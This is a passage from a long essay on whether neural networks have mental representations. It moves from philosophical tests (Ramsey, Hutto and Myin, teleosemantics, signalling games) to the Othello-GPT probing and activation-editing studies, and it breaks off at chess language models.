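The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that the anti-representationalists had chosen favourable cases. Allen could sense the obstacles it avoided, and the governor is connected to the engine it regulates. Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if it requires coordinating behaviour with something absent, as long-range planning does. The Othello network faces such a problem because it never receives the colours of the discs.

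Brooks's advice to look again works only when the needed information is visible, and the earlier moves do not show the colour of any piece. Brooks could accept a partial model in this case and still hold his view about robots that move among the things they sense.

Van Gelder's strongest argument doesn't apply to this network. When researchers give it the transcript of a finished game, its predictions can't change the position, so the network and the board don't determine each other as the governor's arms and the engine do. Van Gelder would have to rely on his other reasons, which Bechtel had answered by saying that a state is a representation if another part of the system uses it to stand in for something. Bechtel could count the decoded board as a representation as soon as later layers used it, but this claim would be no stronger than the one he made about the governor.

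Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, argue that thinking about absent things cannot advance the debate, because whether it requires representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition do. For a radical enactivist like Myin, a creature could keep a trace of something absent without that trace having any content. This seems right about content. The governor's arms settle at an angle that depends on the load, although nothing in the device senses the load, and few people would conclude that the angle is a true or false claim about looms. But a hidden condition does rule out the simplest alternative to an inner model, which is reacting only to current input. Beer's three-neuron agent received the same smell under both pairings, so it could act differently only if its internal state differed.

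## 2007–2019: two tests for claims of representation

Bechtel's notion of representation was broad enough to include the arms of a steam governor. Later philosophers proposed stricter tests. William Ramsey asked what a state must do to count as a representation and not just as another cause. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin asked how any natural state could be true or false of something. In their view, a state could do everything a map does and still have no content, so anyone who claims that the Othello network represents its board has to answer both questions.

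### The job description challenge

To meet Ramsey's job description challenge, anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it serves as one. Describing the state's causes and effects isn't enough, because every working part of a machine has causes and effects.

Detectors fail the challenge. A detector is a state that some condition reliably switches on and that then sets off a response, such as a cell that fires when a vertical edge comes into view. Ramsey compared such states to the firing pin of a gun, which moves when someone pulls the trigger and fires the round. We can understand how the gun works without thinking of the pin as standing for the trigger. By the same reasoning, NETtalk's vowel unit is a relay unless it does more than switch on and set off a response.

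Ramsey also denied that a network's weights represent what it has learned. The network that he, Stich and Garon trained answered "true" to "dogs have fur". He argued that its weights only disposed it to give that answer and did not store the proposition. A bridge is likewise disposed to stand under nine tonnes and collapse under fifteen, though no part of it represents its limit.

Map-like models pass because people already know how maps work. A map's user navigates by relying on a match between the map and the ground. If part of the brain guides behaviour through a similar match, calling it a representation describes how it works. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, compare this to calling the heart a pump, which is reasonable because the heart moves fluid mechanically, as ordinary pumps do.

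Ramsey then applied this standard to whole theories. Lee and Calder report that he considered the classical theory, which treats the mind as a symbol-processing computer, representational because it posits models of the world. He thought connectionist theories, which explain the mind by networks, posit nothing sufficiently like a representation, though Oron Shagrir disputed this in 2012. Ramsey was judging what connectionists had proposed by 2007, and a map-like model inside a network would pass his test.

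Ramsey also refused to define cognition as the processing of representations. If cognition involved representations by definition, finding them in an intelligent system would not be a discovery. Haselager and colleagues had complained that cognitive science had no agreed test for representations. Ramsey's challenge at least gives researchers something to look for that they might not find.

### The conditions for a map-like representation

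A structural representation works because relations among its parts mirror relations among the things it stands for. Lee and Calder, following Paweł Gładziejewski, list four conditions:

1. Structural correspondence: relations among the parts of the vehicle preserve some of the relations among things in the environment that matter to the task.
2. Action guidance: the system exploits this correspondence to guide what it does.
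3. Decouplability: the system can use the structure "offline", when it is not interacting with what the structure corresponds to.
4. Error detection: the system can detect a mismatch between the structure and its target, and then correct the structure.

Suppose a hiker has a hand-drawn map that shows three huts, Alder, Birch and Cedar, as dots. On paper, Alder is 3 cm from Birch and 6 cm from Cedar, and Birch is 4 cm from Cedar. On the ground, those distances are 3, 6 and 4 km. The map meets the condition of structural correspondence because the distances between the dots are in the same proportions as the distances between the huts, even though the dots look nothing like huts.

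The hiker is at Alder and can walk 5 km before dark, so she heads for Birch rather than Cedar. If someone had drawn Cedar 2 cm from Alder, she might have set out for it and run out of daylight a kilometre short. Her success therefore depends on the correspondence, and the map guides her action in the required sense. She could also have planned the walk at home, with no hut in sight, so the map is decouplable. If she walks 3 km in the right direction and finds no hut, she can tell that the map is wrong and redraw it.

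Now suppose that each hut has a bell that rings when someone comes near. These bells are detectors. They covary very reliably with her position, but they are no use to her until she arrives, and she can't plan a route with them.

Lee and Calder's main biological example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Particular cells fire when the rat is in particular places, and the strength of the connections between cells corresponds to distances in the rat's surroundings. Rats appear to use this correspondence to get around and plan routes, and to update it after mistakes.

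Two refinements make the action-guidance condition more exact. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in *Structural Representations* (2017) that the similarity itself must be a cause of success, so that making the structure more or less like its target would make the system do better or worse. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), required that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation among vehicles that corresponds to a relation in the world, and that the relation in the world matter to the system's task. The ink colours on the hiker's map might happen to match the ages of the huts, but if she ignores colour, she doesn't exploit this match, and the colours don't represent ages.

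Without such restrictions, structural correspondence would be too easy to find. A cup, a key and a coin correspond to the three huts if we can choose any relation among them. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, traces this objection to Max Newman, who raised it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Miłkowski's answer is to decide which parts and relations count, based on what affects the system's activity, before asking whether they correspond.

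Structural correspondence, like covariation, is symmetrical, so if a map mirrors the ground, the ground also mirrors the map. Miłkowski points out that people's similarity judgments are not symmetrical, since they rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. But this asymmetry in human judgment can't explain why a structure in a rat's brain is about a maze and not the other way round. The way the structure is used explains this better, just as a hiker consults a map to find her way over the hills and not the reverse.

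The requirement that a system detect its own errors seems too strict. If a captain follows a bad chart onto the rocks and drowns, the chart misrepresented the coast, even though nobody survived to correct it. Lee and Calder present their conditions as sufficient for representation and allow that there may be other ways to represent, so a system that failed the error-detection condition could still have representations. Williams has since asked what an account based on structural correspondence implies for language models.

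### Why covariation is not enough

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin argue that basic minds have no content. They require a naturalistic theory to explain content without assuming any. The only natural information they recognise is covariation, which is everywhere in nature but has no truth conditions. A theory that starts from covariation therefore still has to explain how anything comes to be true or false, which they call the Hard Problem of Content. Roberts describes their argument as a dilemma for defenders of content, who must accept either that information is only covariation, and so isn't content, or that content is a basic property of some physical systems, with no further explanation.

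Their critics often accept that covariation is not content. Miłkowski adds that everything covaries with itself, while most representations don't represent themselves. But he rejects the assumption that naturalistic theories can appeal only to covariation.

Hutto and Myin think that basic minds can be directed at things in the world without having content. A cat stalking a bird adjusts its movements to every hop, and in their view this activity is directed at the bird, even though the cat can't have a false belief about it. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who made directedness central to the study of mind, treated it as the same thing as having content. As Schlicht and Starzak (2019) explain in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, Hutto and Myin instead take directedness to be an attitude of the whole organism, expressed in its behaviour,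 and reserve content for creatures that have mastered social and linguistic practices.

Mohan Matthen, in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, asks what directedness is if cognition is just interaction with the world. Someone who wrestles the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, is wrestling that man whether he knows it or not. Wrestling is an interaction, but it isn't about anything, and the sun warming someone's hair isn't perception.

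Hutto and Myin can answer by appealing to natural selection. In a passage quoted in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2022), they suggest that many states behind basic cognition are reliably caused by certain features of the world, tend to produce certain effects, and exist because selection favoured both properties. Selection favoured cats whose movements followed their prey, whereas the warming of hair has no such history. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the same ideas as the leading naturalistic theory of content.

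### The reply from functions

That theory is teleosemantics, which explains a state's content by the functions that selection or learning gives it. A heart that doesn't pump fails to do what hearts are for. A signal that doesn't match the world can fail in the same way, so it has a standard of correctness, which covariation alone doesn't provide.

Mann and Pain defend Ruth Millikan's version, in which a signal passes between a sender and a receiver that have adapted to each other. A honeybee that has found food performs a dance, and other bees fly to the place that corresponds to it. Their function is to reach food, and they can do this reliably only if the dance corresponds to the food's location. The dance is therefore supposed to correspond to that location, and its content is that there is food at a certain place. If it corresponds to an empty field, it is false. Tree rings can't be false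 because they have no such receiver.

Hutto and Myin reply that a state may have the function of guiding an animal's responses without having the function of representing that "things stand thus and so". They also argue that content presents its object in a particular way. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is, although they are the same planet. Natural selection is not sensitive to such distinctions. If bees have always found flowers, nectar and sugar in the same places, the colony benefited equally whether the dance was about flowers, nectar or sugar, and nothing in the colony's history makes one of them the content of the dance.

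Mann and Pain answer that these are separate demands. A signal can be true or false of a place without presenting that place in any particular way, and Millikan explains cases like the morning star by other means. They seem right about this. It matters more whether a theory can explain truth and falsity at all. They answer that, in Millikan's theory, the receiver's function determines which correspondence a signal ought to have, and each individual signal either has it or doesn't, so the theory does more than add a function to a correlation.

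Even so, Hutto and Myin accept that such signals have functions and can fail. Mann and Pain's example is a car whose headlights come on when a sensor detects that it is getting dark. If a leaf covers the sensor at noon and the lights come on, Mann and Pain can call the signal false, while Hutto and Myin can say that it triggered the lights in the wrong circumstances. They would agree about what the sensor is for, what went wrong and how to fix it, and inspecting the car further would not settle which description is correct.

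Theories that rely on history also make it hard to say what counts as an error. Suppose a young dog learns to chase cats, but while it is learning, a fox at dusk occasionally triggers the same inner state. We could say that the state means "cat" and the dog was mistaken about the fox, or that it means "cat or fox at dusk" and the dog made no mistake. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories based on evolutionary or learning history face a persistent tension between assigning a definite content and leaving room for misrepresentation. He proposes a forward-looking theory instead.

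Matthen suggests another way for content to depend on more than covariation. Suppose Sally believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining then the match is off. We expect her to conclude that the match is off. She draws this conclusion because her mind combines the two states in a way that respects what they carry information about. Covariation alone doesn't guarantee this, because one state could covary with rain and the other with a link between rain and cancelled matches without the two ever interacting. Matthen therefore treats content as a property that states have because of how the whole system uses them, and he thinks the brain's face-recognition system has such content too.

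This suggests testing whether a system combines several states in the way their supposed contents would require, which is more demanding than looking for one state that covaries with one feature. Hutto and Myin might still call the result a well-organised set of responses. But the more kinds of inference the system gets right, the harder it is to explain what refusing to speak of content adds.

### Korbak's argument from language models

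Hutto and Myin do accept that people who have mastered a language have true or false thoughts. Miłkowski accuses them of a double standard. Spoken words are only sounds, so if natural relations such as covariation can't give content to a brain state, it is hard to see how they could give it to a sentence. Roberts complained that *Radicalizing Enactivism* didn't explain enough about how language makes content possible. *Evolving Enactivism* took up this question. In its account of the natural origins of content, contentful thought developed from contentless responses through shared social practices.

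In *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content*, Korbak (2019) used neural language models and signalling games to argue against radical enactivism. He posted the first version in April 2019, three years before Li and colleagues published their Othello study.

He used the language models to answer Hutto and Myin's objection to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. Andy Clark had argued in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) that a system can acquire the knowledge it needs for prediction by trying to predict. For example, trying to guess the next word is a good way to learn the grammar that helps with guessing it. Clark thought of this as a kind of bootstrapping. Hutto (2018), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, argued that Clark's version of the theory can't do what Clark claimed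 it could. If perceiving the world means guessing what is out there, then the guesses already have content, and the theory has to explain where the brain got the content of its earliest guesses. Hutto and Myin called this problem "bootstrap hell".

Korbak replied that unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the data with correct answers, can produce representations with content. A language model's first predictions are meaningless, but training can still improve them. He cited GPT-2, a transformer OpenAI had announced that February, and earlier work by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who trained a small network to predict the words surrounding a given word. The network assigned each word a list of numbers. When the researchers took the list for "Madrid", subtracted the one for "Spain" and added the one for "France", the result was closer to the list for "Paris" than to that of any other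 word.

Korbak is right that learning by prediction doesn't have to start from content, as Elman's network had already shown. But Hutto and Myin can accept this, because a system could learn a great deal about which words occur together without any of its states being true or false. The arithmetic with cities and countries reveals a structure in the network's numbers. To count it as a structural representation of geography, Korbak would also need evidence that the network exploited it, and an explanation of why it is about cities rather than words such as "Paris".

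*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) later gave Korbak's conclusion some support on this last point. It applies theories of content to language models and argues that training on prediction alone may, in limited domains, select for inner states whose content involves the world. This is a version of the reply from functions, with training in place of evolution, so Hutto and Myin would answer it as they answered Millikan.

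Language models are also an awkward example for Korbak, because people with contentful thoughts wrote the text the models are trained on. Hutto and Myin already accept that children start without content and acquire it from people who have it. They could say that a language model picks up traces of a practice that the writers of its training text took part in. Still, if the model had content, that would count against the claim that content requires mastering a social practice, because the model has never used words with anyone to get something done. A network trained on something other than language would be a clearer example.

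### Signalling games

Korbak also argued that Hutto and Myin's own account relies on an equivalent kind of bootstrapping. On that account, the earliest speakers couldn't have had contentful thoughts before linguistic practices existed, so creatures without such thoughts must have interacted until some of their exchanges became true or false. If that was possible, Hutto and Myin need to explain why learning by prediction couldn't also produce content.

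To show how signals can acquire meaning, he used Brian Skyrms's work on signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). Suppose food appears on the left or the right with equal probability. A sender sees where it is and shows a red or a blue light, neither of which means anything at the start. A receiver sees only the light and goes left or right. Both get a reward if the receiver finds the food.

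The players can learn by a simple procedure. For each side where the food might be, the sender has an urn with one red and one blue ball, and draws a ball to choose the light. For each light, the receiver has an urn with one ball marked "left" and one marked "right". After a success, each player returns the ball they drew and adds another of the same kind. At first they succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the food is on the left, the light is red and the receiver goes left. The next time the food is on the left, the sender shows red with probability 2/3, and the receiver responds to red by going left with probability 2/3. Their chance of success is then 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61%. In this simple game, the players almost always come to coordinate nearly perfectly. Red may end up paired with left or with right, depending on early luck, so the meaning is conventional.

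Skyrms measured the content of a signal by how it changes the probability of each state. If the food is on the left 90% of the time when the light is red, then red raises the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.9. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Here it is log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.85 bits, for "left" and log₂(0.1/0.5), about −2.3 bits, for "right". If the light is red when the food is on the right, it raises the probability of "left", which is false, and this looks like misinformation.

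Tree rings meet this standard too. A count of 76 rings raises the probability that a tree is 76 years old, even if the tree is really 80 and failed to form four rings because of drought. In that case the count has raised the probability of a falsehood. So the formula by itself measures only covariation, and Hutto and Myin can dismiss it. Unlike the rings, the lights have a receiver that acts on them and a reward that depends on the result. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), which Korbak co-wrote, criticises Skyrms for preferring to describe signalling as a flow of information, when Lewis had emphasised coordination. Lewis's description seems better for Korbak's purposes, but it makes his case rest on the functions of signals again, so signalling games alone don't compel Hutto and Myin to recognise content.

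They do make it harder to confine content to human language. The urns require no understanding, and very simple systems can play the same game. Korbak argued in *Scaffolded Minds And The Evolution Of Content In Signaling Pathways* (2015) that since Hutto and Myin have to explain language only by how it guides joint action, they have no reason to deny content to the chemical signals of cells. *Communication and Representation* (2020) extends Lewis's model to signalling within a single organism, where one part sends signals to another.

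Hutto and Myin could look for something that human practices have and simple signalling lacks, such as compositional understanding, which lets someone who understands "red cup" and "blue plate" also understand "blue cup". *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) notes a flaw in earlier models: a receiver that loses the information from one part of a message also loses the information from the other parts. The paper presents receivers that learn from the parts separately and do develop compositional understanding, which therefore doesn't seem to require a human community.

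Correction is a better candidate. If someone calls a blue cup red, other people can object that she is wrong, even when nobody loses anything by her mistake. In the signalling game, a misleading light leads only to a missed reward. But people seem able to correct a claim only if they understand what it says. If so, Hutto and Myin can't use correction to explain where content came from unless they can describe an earlier kind of correction that didn't depend on content. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, tries to do this with social norms that don't describe anything. Parents who stop a child from eating with her hands are enforcing a norm without claiming that anything is true, and perhaps early people corrected one another's signals in the same way. That would explain how a signal could be out of place, but not how it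 could come to be false, and Hutto and Myin have denied that a bee's dance can make that transition.

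## 2022–2025: the board decoded from a network trained on Othello moves

Li and colleagues trained their main Othello network, which they named Othello-GPT, on games of random legal moves. People invented the rules, but nobody's thoughts about a position influenced the transcripts. A radical enactivist can trace any content in a language model back to the people who wrote its training text, but that reply is harder to make about Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues released the weights, so others could examine the same network.

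### A disc that changes colour three times

Li and colleagues label the rows of the board A to H from the top and the columns 1 to 8. Othello starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc, which means that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs runs from the new disc to another disc of the player's own colour. Every trapped disc changes colour. A player who can't trap anything has to pass. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

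Suppose Black opens on C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White replies on C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. Black then plays D6, which traps D5 between D6 and D4 and turns it black. D5 has changed colour three times, but it does not appear in the transcript, which is "C5, C6, D6".

### Learning legal moves

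Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer whose residual stream holds 512 numbers at each position. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of the network, gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. The 60 input tokens are arbitrary labels for squares. A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is directly below B4. D5 has no token because it is a central square.

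Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million random games. In such games, all legal moves are about equally likely, so the network can keep its penalty low only by spreading its probability over all of them. Learning which moves are good would not lower the penalty. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on championship games between people, made illegal top predictions 5.17% of the time. It had far less training data, since the researchers had only about 140,000 such games and set aside a fifth of them for testing.

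Othello allows something like 10⁵⁸ different games, so the network can't have memorised them all. Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation by training another network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, yet the network's error rate was only 0.02%. It can't have got these results by recalling whole sequences of moves. Li and colleagues note that some of the same boards may still have appeared in training, because different sequences can lead to the same position.

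### Decoding the board

The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white from the activations after each layer. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which had a hidden layer of their own. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
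| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe chose among three options with an error rate of 20.4%, but empty squares account for most of its success. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right 52.95% of the time. If it recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the other 47% at random, it would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the linear probe. Recognising empty squares is easy, because a square outside the centre stays empty until its token appears. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls the score achievable from simple inputs a "floor" and argues that a probe's score means little without one.

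The nonlinear probe did far better than this baseline, but Goldstein and Levinstein describe how such a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. This is less likely given that the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, whose activations also preserve information about the moves. In the network trained on random games, the probe's error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, as one would expect if the network computes the board over several layers.

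### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations at the latest position in the sequence. If x is the list of activations there, they repeatedly applied this step:

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

B′ is the board that the activations are meant to encode, and p(x) is the set of probabilities that the probe assigns to each square's possible states. L is the probe's loss, the same kind of penalty used to train the network. It increases as the probe assigns less probability to the desired state. The derivative ∂L/∂x points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest, so subtracting it moves the activations towards ones that the probe decodes as B′. α sets the step size. Training the probe works the same way, except that the activations stay fixed and the probe's weights change.

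Later layers can undo a single edit because they also draw on activations from earlier positions in the sequence, which still fit the real game. In one example, the researchers flipped a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer restored its true colour. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped restoring it. Editing five layers in a row, from the fourth to the eighth, worked best. Starting earlier worked less well, probably because the first layers don't yet represent the board reliably. Starting near the end leaves the network too little computation to work out the legal moves for the edited board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing just one layer also had some effect.

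Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For example, changing D5 from black to white after Black opens on C5 produces an unreachable board, because that opening always turns D5 black. White's legal moves then go from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, so the network should stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5.

The score is the number of illegal moves among the network's top predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them, taking as many predictions as there are legal moves on the edited board. If the top five predictions in the example were B5, C4, D3, E6 and C6, the score would be 2, one for including C6 and one for missing F5.

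Editing reduced the average error score from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. Each wrong move counts twice, so the edited scores amount to about one wrong move in 17 edits for reachable boards and one in 33 for unreachable boards. The unreachable boards can't have appeared in training, so the network must combine the states of squares in a way that also works for new arrangements. It might do so by applying many local rules, a possibility later studies have explored.

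The researchers used the same technique to find which squares affect a particular prediction. They edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, presumably because strong players consider more of the board when choosing a move.

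### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way", because their linear probes had failed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the probes had failed because of their labels. They trained linear probes on the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose move the network has to predict.

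The opening C5, C6, D6 shows how much the labels matter:

| Position | Next to play | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white, yours | black, mine |
| After C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| After C6 | Black | white, yours | black, mine |
| After D6 | White | black, yours | black, yours |

D5 changes colour with every move but is always "yours", whereas E5 stays black and alternates between "mine" and "yours".

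With these labels, the best linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. On the same test with black and white labels, the best linear probe reached 75.0% and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%. Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game would give 61.8%.

If a network stores only whose disc it is and whose turn it is, each as a direction, no linear probe can recover the colour. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is to play and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe computes a score am + bt + c, where a, b and c are fixed numbers, and answers "black" if the score is positive and "white" if it is negative. To be right in all four cases, it needs:

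- a + b + c > 0 (mine, Black to play)
- −a − b + c > 0 (yours, White to play)
- a − b + c < 0 (mine, White to play)
- −a + b + c < 0 (yours, Black to play)

Adding the first two lines gives 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives 2c < 0. These can't both be true, so the probe gets at least one case wrong whatever numbers it uses.

A nonlinear probe can work out a disc's colour from its ownership and whose turn it is, using two hidden units. One responds only if the disc is mine and Black is to play, and the other only if it is yours and White is to play. If either responds, the disc is black. This suggests that the original nonlinear probe was itself computing colour from ownership, a small step compared with replaying the captures, which the network had already done.

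Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that finding a legal move requires knowing only which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. A network that codes discs as "mine" and "yours" can apply the same computation to both players, whereas one that coded them by colour would need a different computation on alternate turns. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to moves by the player about to play, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

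### Editing by adding a vector

If the network really stores ownership as a direction, adding that direction to its activations should change the board. Nanda and colleagues tested this with a much simpler edit:

x′ ← x + αd

Here d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α sets how far to move along it. They added the vector to the residual stream at each layer. When they flipped discs, the average score fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as the 0.12 from the original method. This result is better evidence than the original because the earlier method searches through many possible changes and might find an odd set of activations that happens to produce the right output. Adding one fixed direction is much less likely to do that.

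Editing the activations could also erase discs. An occupied square never becomes empty again in Othello, so an erased disc contradicts the transcript the network received. Adding the "empty" direction reduced the score from 2.73 to 0.02. The network's predictions followed the edited activations even though the disc's token was still in the input.

The researchers traced how the network computes whether a square is empty. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves have been played, and the signal they write for each move is nearly opposite to the "empty" direction for that square (the average cosine is −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite). A probe applied after these heads distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The network needs more layers to compute who owns a disc.

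The network also encodes which discs the latest move has flipped. A linear probe for flipped discs reached an F1 of 97.1%, which drops if the probe misses flipped discs or reports flips that didn't happen. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one flipped disc reduced the average score from 1.69 to 0.49, so this information affects the predictions too. The edit works less well than flipping or erasing a disc.

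The network must work out much of the board in parallel, because it has too few layers to update the board move by move through a whole game, as a person replaying it would. In a transformer, each layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions, so a chain of updates can advance by at most one step per layer, and eight layers aren't enough for 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues don't claim to know exactly how the network computes the board in parallel.

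### Legal moves before the full board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work on the network with an account in which it first updates its model of the board and then uses that model to predict legal moves. If this account were complete, the network should always finish updating the board model before it computes the legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the earliest layer at which a probe decoded all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final output step to each layer to find the earliest one where the top predictions matched the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The probes also became less accurate late in the game.

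A possible explanation is that legal moves become easier to guess as the board fills up. Few squares remain empty, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may rely on simpler cues, such as whether the opponent's discs surround an empty square. The network might also need only part of the board. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the test, first requiring only 90% of the squares and then only a minimum set that makes the legal moves playable, and found the same pattern.

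The network still uses the board in the second half of the game. When the researchers edited 1,000 positions after move 30, the average score fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, or that early layers make a rough prediction from simple cues and later layers refine it using the board.

### Shallower networks and other designs

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own networks, with one to eight layers. Linear probes on the eight-layer network confirmed the main result, reaching 99.5% accuracy for "mine" and "yours" but no more than about 76% for black and white. Even their smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board from it.

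To test whether a network uses the board, researchers took a position with two possible next moves and gave the network one of them. They then edited the activations at a single layer to match the board that the other move would have produced, and checked whether the predictions changed to match. Across 50 games, this worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, although the probes were near their most accurate there. It also failed in the one-layer networks, but a network with four layers and one head gave results similar to those of the eight-layer network.

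So a probe can recover a board that no later computation uses. This is unsurprising in a one-layer network, where only the final output step comes after the edited activations.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of networks by training seven language models on Othello transcripts: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, the error rates ranged from about 34% to 77%. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than versions trained from scratch, so knowledge of language doesn't seem to explain the success.

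Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's. After alignment, average cosine similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. Like Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of colour networks, this measures whether two networks arrange their activations alike, but it doesn't show that either arrangement corresponds to a board. The models might be similar because both keep track of which squares are occupied or how far the game has gone. They had also trained on only 20,000 games, and models trained on that many random games still chose illegal moves at least 23% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit the activations. Their study is good evidence that many designs can learn the legal moves, but weaker evidence that they all do it by computing the board.

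### Which premises the results support

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the Othello evidence into three levels: the network predicts legal moves, a probe decodes the board, and editing the decoded board changes the predictions. Predicting legal moves doesn't by itself establish any premise of the argument against anti-representationalism, because a network might do it without representing the board. The decoding and the edits each support a different premise.

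The decoding supports the premise that Othello-GPT's activations carry the state of the board, which is now about as well established as such a claim can be. A linear probe is unlikely to be computing the board itself, and Hazineh and colleagues found the same coding in networks they trained themselves. The premise needs only small amendments, because the network encodes ownership rather than colour and the decoded board becomes less accurate late in the game.

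The edits support the premise that the network uses these activations to succeed, because they show that the board encoded there affects the predictions in the right way, even when no legal game can produce that board. But they don't show that the network uses the full board to find every legal move, and the late-game results suggest that it doesn't. The premise is therefore true as a claim about one way the network succeeds.

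None of these experiments supports the premise that a state is a representation if a system carries and uses it in this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the findings as striking evidence that the network maintains "an internal representation of the external state of the board". That conclusion follows from the decoding only if "representation" is meant in the engineering sense, which doesn't require that the activations can misrepresent the board.

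The experiments make the Othello network a better candidate for having representations than the steam governor. Propping up the governor's arms changes one quantity and produces one response. In the network, the effect of changing D5 depends on the states of the squares around it, and the predictions change as the rules of Othello require. Matthen's account of content suggests a test of whether a system combines its states in the way their supposed contents require. The edits that produce boards unreachable in legal play come close to such a test.

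The edits also help to decide what the network's states represent, if they represent anything. It was unclear whether the governor's arms represent speed or load, but an edit can test whether the network's states represent "mine" or "black". If they represent "mine", adding that direction should turn a disc black when Black is to play and white when White is to play. These edits succeeded, which favours "mine".

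Neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues report a test of mistakes that the network makes without an edit. If it sometimes gets a disc wrong on its own, its predictions should fit the wrong disc, which would show an error that the researchers hadn't introduced. The published figures can't settle whether this happens. A probe accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards, while the top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 positions, so most decoding errors don't lead to an illegal top prediction. That could be because the top move depends on only a few squares, or because the error is in the probe rather than the network.

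## 2021–2025: chess and poker networks, and variables they are never shown

The main Othello network learned from random games, in which only the rules constrained the moves. The network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games gave worse results, so perhaps networks learn a good model of the board only from random play. Chess made this easier to test because far more human games have been recorded than in Othello. Those games also depend on the players' skill, which is in neither the rules nor the transcripts.

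### Asking a network where a piece can go

A year before the Othello study, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer on chess games and tested it using only its outputs. Their transcripts give the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so "f1b5" records a move from f1 to b5 but not that the piece is a bishop. Each square is one token, so the researchers could test the network by giving it the moves so far and then the name of an occupied square. Its next token should be a square that the piece there can move to.

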